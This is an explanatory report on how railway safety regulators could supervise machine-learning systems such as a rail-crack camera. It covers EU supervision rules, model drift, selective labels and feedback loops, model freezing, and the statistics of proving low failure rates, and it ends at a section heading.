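# How railway regulators can supervise systems that combine human operators and learning machines

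## What do railway regulators check today, and what did the French regulator say was missing?

Railway safety regulators are public bodies that decide which companies may run trains or manage track, approve their equipment, and later check that they keep their risks under control. EU law calls each of them a national safety authority, and the French one is the Établissement public de sécurité ferroviaire (EPSF). A regulator cannot watch every train, so it mostly examines how a railway company manages its own safety, including whether the right procedures exist, whether staff follow them, and whether they achieve their purpose. These process and procedure controls were developed for people, equipment and written rules. Railway companies now also want to use machines that learn part of their behaviour from data, often alongside a human operator such as a driver, signaller or maintenance planner.

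In October 2019, Laurent Cebulski, then authorisation director at EPSF, argued in *Digital transformation of the rail sector* that process and procedure controls must come to combine the human factor with the "intelligent machine" factor (Cebulski, 2019). He wrote that this would require other ways of questioning and probably "auditing approaches that remain to be built". He also discussed technical objects that produce data and then adapt their behaviour to those data "through a learning loop", and argued that regulators must understand how such objects work and need firm legal provisions to rely on.

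In this short conference paper, Cebulski identifies the problem but does not solve it. Supervision gets one sentence in a list of five challenges. The others are the training of assessors, the regulator's access to safety data, the division of legal responsibility, and the risk that manufacturers will build machines to pass the regulator's tests and overlook the safety of the whole system. Cebulski also suggests some questions an inspector could ask about an algorithm, but does not explain how the inspector would check the answers.

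He explains more fully why he expects trouble. Regulators have traditionally judged a risk by how often an event happens and how bad it is, estimating both from experience with similar equipment. He points out that no accident record exists for trains driven by artificial intelligence (AI) or for obstacle detection by lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The regulator then has to ask how far it can trust the company's data and models, which requires skills outside railway engineering. He even claims that only AI can monitor and evaluate AI. The paper offers little support for that claim, and EPSF's later work suggests relying instead on people with the training and tools to judge a machine's output.

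### Permission first, supervision afterwards

Regulators control railway safety in two stages. The first is authorisation, the permission they give before use, which can cover a vehicle, a fixed installation or a company. A train operator needs a "single safety certificate", which the EU Agency for Railways sometimes issues itself, and an infrastructure manager needs a "safety authorisation". The applicant has to show that the new equipment or company will not lower the safety of the network, a principle that Cebulski calls immutable. EU Regulation 402/2013 on risk assessment sets out how to show this.

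Supervision is the checking a regulator does after it has given permission. A company controls its risks through a safety management system, which is its documented arrangements for doing so. The EU Agency for Railways' *Supervision guide* (2018) explains that the people who assess a certificate usually see this system only on paper, so supervision checks whether it works in practice. The agency suggests extra supervision for newcomers early in the life of the certificate, and some regulators have given first entrants certificates lasting less than five years.

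The two stages also depend on each other. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/761* (2018), which governs supervision, requires regulators to accept product certificates and authorisations that follow EU law as proof that the company can meet the corresponding requirements. Inspectors therefore don't have to test the same component twice. But this assumes that the product in service hasn't changed in any important way since it was certified, which is more likely to be true of a brake valve than of a machine whose behaviour changes with use.

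### One turn of the supervision cycle

Suppose an infrastructure manager mounts cameras on a train. Software searches the pictures for cracks in the rails and proposes repairs to a maintenance planner, who decides which to order.

Supervision of that company begins with a strategy. The regulator uses earlier findings, accident investigations, the company's annual safety report and complaints from the public to pick the activities with the most serious risks or the weakest control. The European Commission requires it to include, where relevant, risks that arise from human and organisational factors. Inspectors are scarce, so the regulator also has to decide what to leave out. The EU Agency for Railways gives the example of broken rails. If the infrastructure manager knows about the problem and has a programme to deal with it, the regulator may do better to spend its time elsewhere. That is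 sensible advice as long as the programme works. Here the programme is the camera system, and good documentation could lead inspectors to skip it when they ought to check whether it works.

The regulator then turns the strategy into a plan that lists the companies to visit, the reasons for choosing them, the staff available and the techniques they will use. It explains the outline to the companies in advance.

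On the visits, inspectors interview people at several levels, since a director and a planner may give different accounts of the same procedure. They read procedures, training files and maintenance records. They also take samples. For example, an inspector might pick twenty repair proposals and follow each one from the picture to the mended rail. Inspectors can also watch the work. The agency's list of techniques includes data analysis and cab rides to observe drivers, and the equivalent of a cab ride here would be a morning beside the maintenance planner. The agency recommends mixing audits of the whole management system with inspections on the ground, because each technique has weaknesses that another can offset.

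The regulator classes each finding as a major non-compliance or a less serious "area of concern". A major non-compliance is so far from what the regulator expects that the company must correct it under the regulator's direction or risk having its certificate restricted or withdrawn. For an area of concern, the regulator records the problem and tells the company to improve. An inspector might record a concern if the planner had never been trained on the camera system, but would almost certainly record a major non-compliance if trains kept running at full speed over rails that the system had marked as cracked and nobody had examined.

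Enforcement must be proportionate to the risk. The agency describes a "risk gap" between where a company would be if it applied all the rules properly and where it actually is. A wider gap calls for a stronger response. A regulator can issue an urgent safety alert, impose temporary measures, or start the process of restricting or revoking the certificate, though the sanctions depend on national law. The company draws up an action plan, and the regulator evaluates how well the company has carried it out. The results inform the next strategy and the next renewal of the certificate.

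The European Commission also lists the competences that supervising staff need. Staff must know the rules and the railway, think critically, have experience with safety management systems, and be good at interviewing, solving problems and working in a team. These skills can be spread across a team. The list does not mention data or software, but it does not prevent a regulator from adding a specialist.

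### What the railway company has to show

Much of what inspectors look for on these visits comes from a companion text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/762* (2018), which sets out what a safety management system must contain. It has one annex for train operators and another, worded largely the same, for infrastructure managers. Each company must identify its operational, organisational and technical risks, including those from workload, job design, fatigue and unsuitable procedures. It must also define who is responsible for what, keep its staff competent, prepare for emergencies and investigate its accidents. Top management has overall responsibility.

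Several of these duties apply to the crack camera, though they don't mention it. The company must make sure that its monitoring and measuring equipment is fit for its intended purpose. It must use recognised human-factors methods to take account of what people can and cannot do when it designs equipment and tasks. Before it makes a change, it must identify the risks, including those of the changeover itself. It must monitor the safety performance of its suppliers, which matters if an outside firm built and updates the software. It must also check that its procedures are effective and that the system as a whole achieves the expected outcomes.

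Neither regulation mentions machine learning. Britain's regulator, among others, considers general safety duties sufficient if companies and inspectors apply them properly. That position is understandable because these provisions are broad. For example, a camera that misses cracks is not fit for its purpose, whatever technology it uses. Cebulski expected safety management systems to change because people would make different decisions once machine analysis guided them.

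Both texts date from 2018, and the records up to mid-2026 contain no substantive revisions. An amending regulation of June 2020 changed only the dates from which they apply. In March 2026 the European Commission's *Berichtigung der Delegierten Verordnung (EU) 2018/762 der Kommission* (2026) corrected one phrase in the German version, so that safety objectives now relate to "priority" risks instead of "main" ones.

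A larger revision may follow. In *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review*, Michiels and Spanhoff (2025) explained on behalf of the EU Agency for Railways why it wanted a mandate to review both regulations, along with the EU's rules on risk assessment, monitoring and safety targets. By 24 June 2026, a draft mandate was before the committee in which member states deal with railway safety. According to the Swedish regulator Transportstyrelsen's report on the committee's meeting, *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026), the review would consider technical development and digitalisation and clarify who is responsible for safety tasks that companies outsource. The chair intended to hold a vote the same day if the discussion allowed. Even with a mandate, the agency would still have to draft a recommendation before the Commission could change either regulation.

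### Checking that the procedures work

Railway regulators are already expected to do more than tick boxes. The EU Agency for Railways says explicitly that an inspection must establish both that a process is in place and how well it works, because ticking off a document proves only that the document exists. The European Commission also wants regulators to check that companies use their safety arrangements effectively in daily operation.

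EPSF has moved the same way through experience. In *The EPSF's Vision for railway safety and interoperability*, a 2025 strategy paper with a foreword by Cebulski, by then managing director, EPSF says that after it was created in 2006 it checked almost nothing but compliance with the rules. It now considers compliance a prerequisite but "far from sufficient". It carries out around 300 inspections a year, and it holds that regulators must use samples to judge whether a company's arrangements are relevant and effective. Findings can lead to a formal notice, or to the suspension, restriction or withdrawal of an authorisation. Companies also send EPSF more than 20,000 reports of safety events each year, which give it some information about what happens on the line as well as what the manuals prescribe.

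The strategy paper also lists conditions for tools that process large amounts of safety data. The method should be unbiased, explainable and auditable, and its results should be compared with reality. The company must demonstrate that the expert who reads the results can make an informed decision, with people in control of the overall process. EPSF does not describe how an inspector would audit such a tool, and little had changed on that point since 2019.

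The gap Cebulski pointed to is therefore narrower than his wording suggests. Regulators already want to know whether a company's arrangements work, but this is harder to find out when a machine that has learned its task does part of the work. An inspector can ask a planner why she postponed a repair but cannot question the camera system in the same way, and the company's records may list only the cracks that a person or machine detected.

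### How the crack camera learns

EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a note on the conditions for authorising systems with machine learning, explains how these systems differ from ordinary railway software. In ordinary software, people write the rules. To find cracks, for example, they might write a rule for the computer to report any dark line above a certain length on the surface of the rail. If the rules are complete, the programmers code them correctly and the computer executes them correctly, the result will be as expected. An assessor can check each of these conditions in turn.

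A learning system gets its rules through training. Engineers collect a large number of rail pictures and label each one as cracked or sound. For each picture, a learning program applies its current settings, compares its answer with the label, and adjusts the settings if the two differ. The model is the part of the machine whose behaviour is set by this training. (EPSF also describes learning without labels or with rewards, but learning from labelled examples is the natural choice for detecting cracks.) Engineers choose the model's general form, but not the value of each setting. The computer can therefore execute everything correctly and still give a wrong answer, because the settings do not suit the picture. The assessor has to judge whether the training was sound as well as check the code.

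EPSF identifies three causes of such errors. First, the type of model chosen may be unable to represent the true boundary between cracked and sound rails. Second, the training pictures may not represent conditions on the line, for example if nearly all of them show dry track in summer. Third, training may settle on parameter values that are better than any similar values, even though much better ones exist further away. Especially because of the second problem, a statement of accuracy means little without a scope of use, which is the set of conditions, such as speed, light and weather, for which the regulator approved the system.

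After training, a company can freeze the model, which means keeping its learned values fixed for as long as the system is in service. It can instead close the learning loop by feeding new pictures, and perhaps the planner's corrections, back into training. For now, EPSF wants companies to freeze the model when they bring it into service, because investigators could otherwise struggle to recreate what the system did on the day of an accident. It still lists as an open question whether freezing is both necessary and sufficient to recreate the system's behaviour.

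If the camera system reports a crack where there is only a scratch or a smear of grease, the planner can send a track inspector to look at the rail. The system may also miss a real crack, which is called a missed detection or false negative. EPSF takes the view that the human operator cannot correct this error, because the system shows them nothing to check. This seems right for a planner who works only from the system's list. It would be too pessimistic for a railway that also sends track inspectors out on foot and compares their findings with the system's. The inspector who samples twenty repair proposals cannot find missed cracks that way either, because the sample contains only cases that the system reported.

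The 2023 note is a first reflection, and EPSF presents it as one. An internal working group wrote it to start a discussion between railway safety experts and machine-learning experts, and the foreword contains the admission that EPSF "has no expertise in the field of machine learning". It deals mainly with authorisation, which would cover the whole vehicle or installation and never the learned part by itself. EPSF arrives at four requirements:

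- The applicant must be able to demonstrate how accurate each output of the system is within a given scope of use.
- A monitoring process must ensure that this accuracy lasts, for example as the cameras age.
- After an incident or accident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the system did.
- The people who use or investigate the system must have the skills and tools to judge its output critically.

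EPSF considers some of these already achievable and expects others to need further research. It raises sixteen questions about them, including how many tests are enough to prove a system's accuracy and whether anyone can continuously track changes in the world that the system has to recognise.

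## How does a learning loop change a system after it has been approved?

When a regulator authorises equipment with a learned part, most of the evidence is statistical. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, a conference paper from EPSF by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, says that a formal proof of such a system's accuracy is difficult to envisage at present. The company seeking authorisation therefore has to test the model on many examples and infer how often it will be wrong. That inference holds for the version tested, in similar conditions, with people using the system as they did during the tests.

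After a system is approved, its model may keep learning in service, or engineers may retrain it elsewhere and issue a new version. Even if the model stays the same, its surroundings, its sensors and the habits of the people who use it can change.

### Four ways for behaviour to change

A model that learns in service adjusts its settings as new data arrive. Risca, Lourenço and Marreiros (2025), in *Boosting-inspired online learning with transfer for railway maintenance*, propose this for detecting damaged wheels. Sensors on the track measure each passing train, and the system adds small neural networks when new combinations of train type, speed, load and track condition appear. The design is meant to prevent "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. It reached an average accuracy of 93% across the different conditions, against 54% for a comparison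 model that learned in isolation. All the trains were simulated, however, and Risca and colleagues write that the use of continual learning in railways "remains limited", so this kind of change is best treated as a proposal for now.

Offline retraining is closer to everyday practice. *Augmenting train maintenance technicians with automated incident diagnostic suggestions* (Tod, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that the Belgian railway company SNCB-NMBS had already put into production. When a fault delays a train by six minutes or more, the model uses the event codes the train sent around that time to suggest which of twelve categories, such as doors, brakes or couplings, contains the cause. Technicians can see the suggestion on a phone, tablet or laptop. On incidents outside its training data, the model typically scored around 80% on a measure that accounts for both wrong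 and missed suggestions. The engineers expect to retrain it while it is in use, because on-board software changes, new faults appear and old ones disappear.

A frozen model can also drift, which means it becomes less accurate even though nobody has changed it. EPSF lists several possible causes. A sensor ages, or a workshop replaces it with one of a different sensitivity. A workshop fits a windscreen of a different colour in front of a camera. The railway installs a new type of signal gantry that looks unlike those in the training pictures. None of these is a software change, so a workshop that fits a new windscreen might see no reason to tell the people who maintain the model. EPSF asks whether the usual process for assessing changes to the railway is enough to deal with these cases.

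Systems already in use have to cope with drift. At SNCB, the event codes depend on the software on board each train, and the engineers deliberately chose training data from a period when that software varied little. In Britain, the national regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), describes the use of Automated Intelligent Video Review in *ORR's approach to innovation*. This system applies machine learning to video from train-mounted cameras to pick out features such as vegetation and hazards on or near the line. Camera lenses age and lineside scenery changes, so the system's accuracy could drift even if its supplier never retrains it.

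People change as well. A technician who has seen fifty correct suggestions may read less of the event trace before agreeing with the next one. Another who has seen several bad suggestions may stop looking at them. In both cases the technician and the model together produce different results, even though the model has not changed. Tod and colleagues, writing about a system in service, ask how technicians can keep their confidence in it and still have "enough critical sense not to blindly trust" it. They do not measure any change in the technicians' habits, so estimates of the effect's size have to come from experiments elsewhere.

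How much these changes matter for safety depends on what railways let the systems do. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), writing from the train manufacturer Alstom, say that the industry currently applies AI only to functions that are not safety-critical, because its standards are so strict. A tool that helps a workshop diagnose door faults is clearly not safety-critical, but a crack finder is harder to classify. It does not control trains, but if it misses a crack, the rail can break under a train. Track inspectors who walk the line may find the crack in time, but if the company has cut back those walks because the camera seems to work well, a missed crack becomes much more dangerous, even though nobody has changed the software.

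The question is becoming more pressing because inspection is one of the areas where railways are adopting AI. In a survey that the consultancy Princeton Consultants (2026) presented in April, automated inspection and monitoring was among the top three AI applications already creating value in rail. About 48% of respondents expected it to have a great or transformational impact by 2028. The 48% figure reflects expectations and comes from a firm that advises on such projects, but it suggests that cameras that detect cracks will become more important.

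### One turn of the loop

Cebulski did not trace the steps of the learning loop. The Belgian system provides a real example:

1. **Output.** Seconds after the platform has received the incident and its event codes, the model suggests a cause, for example the doors.
2. **Human action.** The vehicle reaches a workshop and a technician examines it.
3. **Record.** The technician logs the cause, which can take days.
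4. **New training data.** The platform stores the logged cause with the event codes. If the technician and the model disagree, designated experts decide what the cause really was.
5. **New model.** Engineers can retrain the model on the larger collection. The suggestions of the new version then begin the next turn.

The expert check in the fourth step is useful, but it happens only when the technician disagrees with the system's suggestion. If a technician accepts a wrong suggestion, the experts don't review it, and the mistake enters the training data as a confirmed diagnosis. This is more likely if technicians see the suggestion before forming their own opinion, which the timing allows.

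The Belgian loop does have one strong safeguard. Every incident in it has already delayed a train, so a technician looks for the cause regardless of what the model outputs, if anything. The crack camera from the previous section lacks this safeguard if the company uses the camera's output to decide where people look.

### Nine hundred out of a thousand

Suppose a network has 1,000 rail defects, and the camera system flags 900 of them. The company sends crews only to the flagged sites, where they find and repair all 900. Nobody visits the other 100 sites, so the database lists them as sound track.

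| | On the track | In the company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 1,000 | 900 |
| Defects that the system flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 100% |

The system did flag every defect that the company knows about, so a manager who calculates the detection rate from these records makes no arithmetic mistake and hides nothing.

Crews will also visit some flagged sites, find only a scratch or a smear of grease, and correctly record those sites as sound. The data for the next round of training will therefore be accurate about false alarms but not about missed defects. The new version will probably send crews on fewer wasted trips, which the company could reasonably take as a sign that the system is improving.

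Suppose that 850 of the 1,000 defects are obvious cracks, and the system flags them all. The other 150 are faint cracks, and it flags only the 50 that it happened to photograph in good light. The new training data then contain 50 pictures of faint cracks labelled "cracked" and 100 labelled "sound". If the new model treats all 150 pictures as one kind, it will estimate the chance of a crack in such a picture at one in three. If it flags only pictures that are more likely than not to show a crack, it will miss every faint crack. It would find 850 of the next 1,000 defects if the mix stayed the same, so the true detection rate would fall from 90% to 85%, while the company's records would still show 100%.

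The new model might instead distinguish good light from poor. It would then still find the 50 faint cracks in good light, but it would miss faint cracks in poor light because it would have learned from the training data that they are harmless. The first version also missed those cracks, but that was because it was not good enough at recognising them.

Statisticians call this a problem of selective labels, because a label exists only where somebody decided to check. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the recorded label as $Y = ZY^*$. For the railway, $Y$ is the label in the database, $Z$ is 1 if a crew visited the site and 0 otherwise, and $Y^*$ is the true condition of the rail, with 1 for cracked and 0 for sound. If no crew visits a cracked rail, its label is $0 \times 1 = 0$, the same as for a sound rail.

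Medicine has long had a similar problem, called verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients they already suspect of having a disease, they can misjudge how well they detect it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that how labels are produced is central to both training and evaluating a model. Testing the new version against the railway company's old database will not reveal the problem, because the database contains the same 100 wrong labels.

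The company will eventually discover some of the missed cracks, either when they grow enough for the camera to detect them or when the rail breaks. If it has kept the earlier pictures, it could then correct their labels. But by then trains will have been running over these cracks for weeks or months.

### When a model's outputs change its data

The crack camera is an example of "performative prediction", in which a model's outputs alter the data it later learns from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a bank that considers a loan applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the prediction helps cause the default.

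Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed source and looks for the settings that give the smallest average error on them. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. They define its performative risk as

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's settings, and $D(\theta)$ is the data that arise when people act on a model with those settings. $Z$ is one case from these data (not the visit indicator in the earlier formula), $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is about that case, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The performative risk is therefore the model's average error on the data that its own use produces. If engineers change the settings, they change both the model's answers and the cases on which they will later judge it.

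When using a model changes the data, engineers can respond by retraining it in rounds. In each round, they collect the data that arose under the current model, choose the settings that best fit those data and put the new model into service. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles on one model if the data change little enough when the model changes and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions. Without those conditions, it may never settle. The model it settles on is "performatively stable", which means that retraining it on data from its own use produces the same model.

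A model can be stable and still perform badly. In the invented example, the version that ignores all faint cracks is stable. Crews never visit those cracks, so the database records them as sound, and the next round of training leaves the model unchanged. An engineer who saw that the settings had stopped changing might conclude that the model had finished learning, although it was missing 150 defects in every 1,000.

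Calculating the performative risk would not help either if the company measured errors against its own database. Apart from false alarms, the model's predictions match the database at every site, so the average error would be close to zero. The calculation is useful only if the data include the true condition of rails that the system did not flag.

The first model in the example already had a weakness, but a loop can also spoil a model that starts without one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommendation system whose model starts unbiased. Each decision makes the predicted outcome 20% more or less likely, and the system retrains on the results. Its predictions move away from users' real preferences until, after roughly 10,000 steps, the error settles at about 0.2 in opposite directions for two groups. Because railways differ from recommendation systems, the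 simulation can't be used to estimate how fast a crack finder would deteriorate, but it shows that accuracy at approval does not protect a model from the loop.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between using predictions to change the world and learning from the world afterwards. In the paper's worst case, the sample a model learns from "deceptively" fulfils its predictions, while they are wrong for the wider population. The railway company's sample is its database, where the unflagged track appears sound, and the population is the track itself.

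Retraining can also move a model's scores towards the truth. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that this happens even when the model strongly influences its data, as long as the data keep some signal that does not depend on the model and the training includes suitable damping. In the simplest version of his mathematics, each new score is a mixture of the truth and the previous score. If, again with invented figures, the truth contributes one tenth and the previous score nine tenths, a crack that first scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 would score 0.1 after one retraining and 0.19 after two. It would first exceed 0.5 after the seventh.

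This does not help with the missed cracks in the railway example, because the database lists unflagged sites as "sound" whatever the condition of the rail. Crews could correct some of these labels by also visiting some unflagged sites, but the company would then have to list the rest as "not checked". If crews visited one unflagged site in ten and the database still listed the other nine as sound, wrong labels would outnumber correct ones by nine to one among the missed cracks.

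Developers can also test each new version on data from outside the loop. *LP Mining with LP2Graph* (2026) describes this precaution for software that labels the components of mathematical models for rescheduling trains. The software adds some of its own predictions to its training data, which, according to the paper, "can amplify errors". The developers therefore retest it after every round on a separate set labelled by people, and can return to an earlier version if the results get worse. A crack finder could use the same method, but the separate set would have to include faint cracks found without the camera.

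### Is it enough to freeze the model?

EPSF argues for freezing the model because investigators need to be able to reproduce events after an accident. To do that, they need the system as it was at the time and the data it received. Freezing the model preserves the system's state, but keeping the data requires a recorder, whether or not the company lets the system continue learning.

Reproducibility alone does not quite justify a freeze, because a company could let a model change and keep a copy of every version. *LP Mining with LP2Graph* describes a similar approach, in which the versions and human decisions are logged so that the whole loop can be replayed. Keeping every version would be a heavy burden if the model changed after every train, but it doesn't seem impossible in principle.

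A better reason to freeze the model is that the regulator approves it based on a company's accuracy measurements of one version. If the model changes itself the following week, those measurements no longer describe the version in use. A freeze also helps the human operators. A maintenance planner may learn over a year that the camera system is unreliable on wet rails, and this knowledge remains useful only while the model stays the same.

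But freezing prevents only the first of the four kinds of change. Drift continues, and a frozen model cannot adapt to an ageing lens, as a learning model perhaps could. The planner may still come to trust the system too much. The loop also continues if the company trains the next version on its records. The damage in the crack example could have happened even if both models had been frozen in service, because it arose when engineers trained the second model on records that the first had shaped.

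A freeze also delays the correction of known faults. Suppose a track inspector discovers in March that the camera system misses cracks beside welds. Engineers might have a better version by April, but the old one stays in service until the company has tested the new one and obtained any approval it needs. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider it feasible to detect when incoming data no longer resemble the training data. But if the model then needs retraining, the company must also revise the documented conditions in which it may operate, a process they call "costly and long". Manufacturers have an interest in quicker and cheaper updates, but a company that faces a long process for every correction may also be tempted to wait and fix small faults in batches, which would leave each fault uncorrected for longer.

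Until the new version is in use, the company can send track inspectors to the welds, or narrow the scope of use so that the camera no longer counts as the check on those parts of the rail. This is a good argument for freezing the first systems of this kind, because people can work around a known fault if it stays the same, but a model that keeps changing may develop faults that nobody has looked for.

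The argument is much weaker if nobody discovers the fault. Monitoring, which EPSF requires, and periodic review of certification, which it raises as a possibility, can help find such faults. For the crack camera, monitoring would need evidence from outside the system's own flags, such as the findings of track inspectors who choose their sites independently. A monthly chart of the detection rate in the company's database would have stayed at 100% while the true rate fell from 90% to 85%.

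## Why can a railway company follow every procedure and still field an unsafe model?

An inspector who visited the company that uses the crack camera could find no breach of procedure. Staff labelled the pictures according to a written instruction, engineers logged every training run, a manager signed off the new version, and the planner completed her course. These records could all be genuine even though the new version misses 150 defects in every 1,000 and the old one missed 100.

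Such records are process evidence, because they show how people built and managed a system. Performance evidence shows how often the system's output is right in the conditions where the railway uses it. For ordinary software, inspectors have good reason to rely mostly on process evidence.

### Why good process is good evidence for ordinary software

To develop software that keeps a train's doors locked while the train is moving, an engineer writes down the rule. A colleague asks what should happen if the speed sensor fails, so the engineer adds a rule for that. A programmer writes the code, a reviewer compares it with the rules line by line, and testers try each case, including the failed sensor. They may all overlook something, but each has a fair chance of catching an earlier mistake because they can compare the code with a written description of what it should do.

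Railway standards sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) and require more of this checking where a failure would be more dangerous. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues list the tolerable hazard rates for these levels, from less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at SIL 1 to less than one in 100 million hours at SIL 4. Nobody could watch a program for long enough to confirm the strictest of these rates. Aviation deals with the same difficulty in a similar way. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the guidelines for aircraft software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Engineers calculate those only for hardware and rely on a rigorous development process to find and correct mistakes in software.

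*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers traditionally build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The engineers split a claim about the whole system into claims about its parts, then support each of these with design checks and test results. This method depends on a precise specification to check the parts against.

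### What correct execution leaves open

Nobody can write a complete specification of which pixels make up a crack. EPSF illustrates this difficulty using a model that recognises a "path clear" signal. Every picture the camera could take within its scope of use can be thought of as a point on a map, with a boundary around the pictures that show a clear signal. Nobody knows exactly where the real boundary runs, and the model's boundary can differ from it because of the model's form, unrepresentative data or imperfect training, the three reasons already described for the crack camera.

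A company can follow every procedure and still choose an unsuitable type of neural network, collect incomplete data or end training with poor settings. Its engineers can document why they chose a type of network, but they can't measure how far it is from a boundary they don't know. The company can collect pictures from every line in every month, as planned, and still have none of a signal with the low sun behind it, because nobody thought to include the angle of the sun in the plan. The training log can show that the error had stopped falling, but this also happens when training has missed much better settings. EPSF asks whether a company should have to prove that training reached the best possible result. That seems unnecessary, since a model may be good enough without the best settings, but someone then has to test whether it is.

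The usual software checks don't fill the gap. One of them is code coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the international standards bodies, treats this measure as inapplicable to AI. For example, a simple neural network performs much the same calculations on every picture, so a test with a single picture can run nearly all of the code and still show almost nothing about how the network will handle the next one.

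The trouble is that hardly any picture taken on the line will be identical to one that the engineers tested. People sometimes blame unpredictability instead. *Digital Train Control* (Erskine and Milburn, 2019), for instance, points out that railway safety standards originally assumed mostly deterministic systems, whose output follows predictably from their input. But a frozen model is deterministic too. As Pai notes, the same input always produces the same output, right or wrong.

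Process evidence is still worth having. EPSF wants the company to justify the form of the model, the training data, the validation method and the test hardware. An inspector who reads the data collection plan may well notice that nobody considered the sun. But finding no such gap is only weak evidence that the model works.

### Six outputs and one accuracy figure

Companies often summarise a model's performance as a single percentage. EPSF uses a simplified obstacle detector for a train to show why this is not enough. A camera films the track ahead, and the model assigns the scene to one of six categories: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train carries on if there is no obstacle detected, and makes an emergency stop for a human, animal, tree or rock. For smoke, it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because a fire beside the line could spread to a train stopped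 next to it.

The consequences of a wrong output therefore differ greatly:

| Ahead of the train | Output | Reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Animal | Emergency stop | The same as for the correct output |
| Nothing | Rock | Emergency stop | Delay, and perhaps some bruised passengers |
| Human | No obstacle | None | Possible collision |
| Smoke | Tree | Emergency stop | Train stands beside a fire |
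| Human | Smoke | Acceleration | Possible collision at higher speed |

EPSF concludes that the safety demonstration depends on the model's accuracy for two classes, "no obstacle" and "smoke". Overall accuracy also counts errors that endanger nobody, such as confusing a tree with a rock.

The more dangerous of two models can have the higher overall accuracy. In a hypothetical test of 100,000 scenes, 100 contain an obstacle. A model that always outputs "no obstacle" is right in 99.9% of the scenes. A model that detects all 100 obstacles but also raises 500 false alarms is right in only 99.5%.

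A separate figure for each output helps only if the company calculates the right one. The useless model's "no obstacle" output is correct 99.9% of the times it appears, because the track is nearly always clear. The regulator needs to know how often the model outputs "no obstacle" when an obstacle is there, which for this model is every time. In its own summary, EPSF avoids this problem by asking for a maximum probability for each wrong output that could lead to a hazard. It also counts a correct output as inaccurate if it arrives too late to use.

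EPSF asks for less when a model only advises a human operator. The company should at least state the accuracy it expects, but it does not have to guarantee it. This is reasonable for false alarms, which a planner can check, but harder to defend for missed cracks, which EPSF itself assumes the human operator cannot correct.

### Counting failure-free hours

EPSF leaves open how many tests are enough. Erskine and Milburn suggested observing systems over a long period, with a driver on board, until they were "proven in use".

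Assume that a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour and that one hour has no influence on the next. The probability that it runs for $n$ hours without a failure is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a run, set this probability to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

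If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, a run this long without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call $3/n$ the 95% upper bound.

It can be compared with the failure rates that the European Commission (2013) set as design targets for technical systems in Regulation 402/2013. If a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure is "highly improbable". The EU Agency for Railways (ERA) defines this in its glossary entry *Highly improbable* as at most $10^{-9}$ failures per operating hour. For a "critical" accident, which is less severe, the target is $10^{-7}$.

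To support a failure rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour by observation alone, a company needs about $3 \times 10^7$ hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulates $5 \times 10^6$ hours a year, so it would need six years to support this rate and 600 years to support a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour.

If the company retrains the model every month and the evidence for each version has to start from zero, the fleet logs only about 417,000 hours on each version before the next one replaces it. Even a month without failures supports a failure rate of only about $7 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, which is within the range for SIL 1, the lowest level. Continuing this way for a century would not show that any version met the $10^{-7}$ target.

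These figures assume no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$ and the six years to nine and a half. The figures also assume that every train has the same version and equivalent sensors, that future conditions resemble past ones, and that somebody notices every failure. The company with the crack camera would not meet the last condition. Its database showed no missed cracks because nobody had looked for them.

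The assumption that the hours are independent is also doubtful. A thousand trains running through the same sunny week provide much less information than the same number of independent hours would. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied this problem using a nuclear power plant's protection system. They found that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software with an unacceptably high failure probability may still be very likely to pass a long series of similar tests.

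Waiting for obstacles to turn up is a slow way to test an obstacle detector. If each train meets one obstacle in 10,000 hours, the fleet meets about 42 in a month. Detecting all 42 shows only that the model probably misses fewer than 7% of obstacles. The company could instead test the model on staged or recorded obstacles. To keep missed obstacles below $10^{-7}$ per hour, the model can miss no more than one in 1,000, and by the same rule 3,000 tests without a miss would support that. A limit of $10^{-9}$ would require 300,000 tests. A trial with 3,000 obstacles is expensive but much quicker than six years of driving. However, it is hard to find 3,000 obstacles that differ enough from each other and resemble what trains will meet on the line.

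### Nobody asks ordinary software for 600 years

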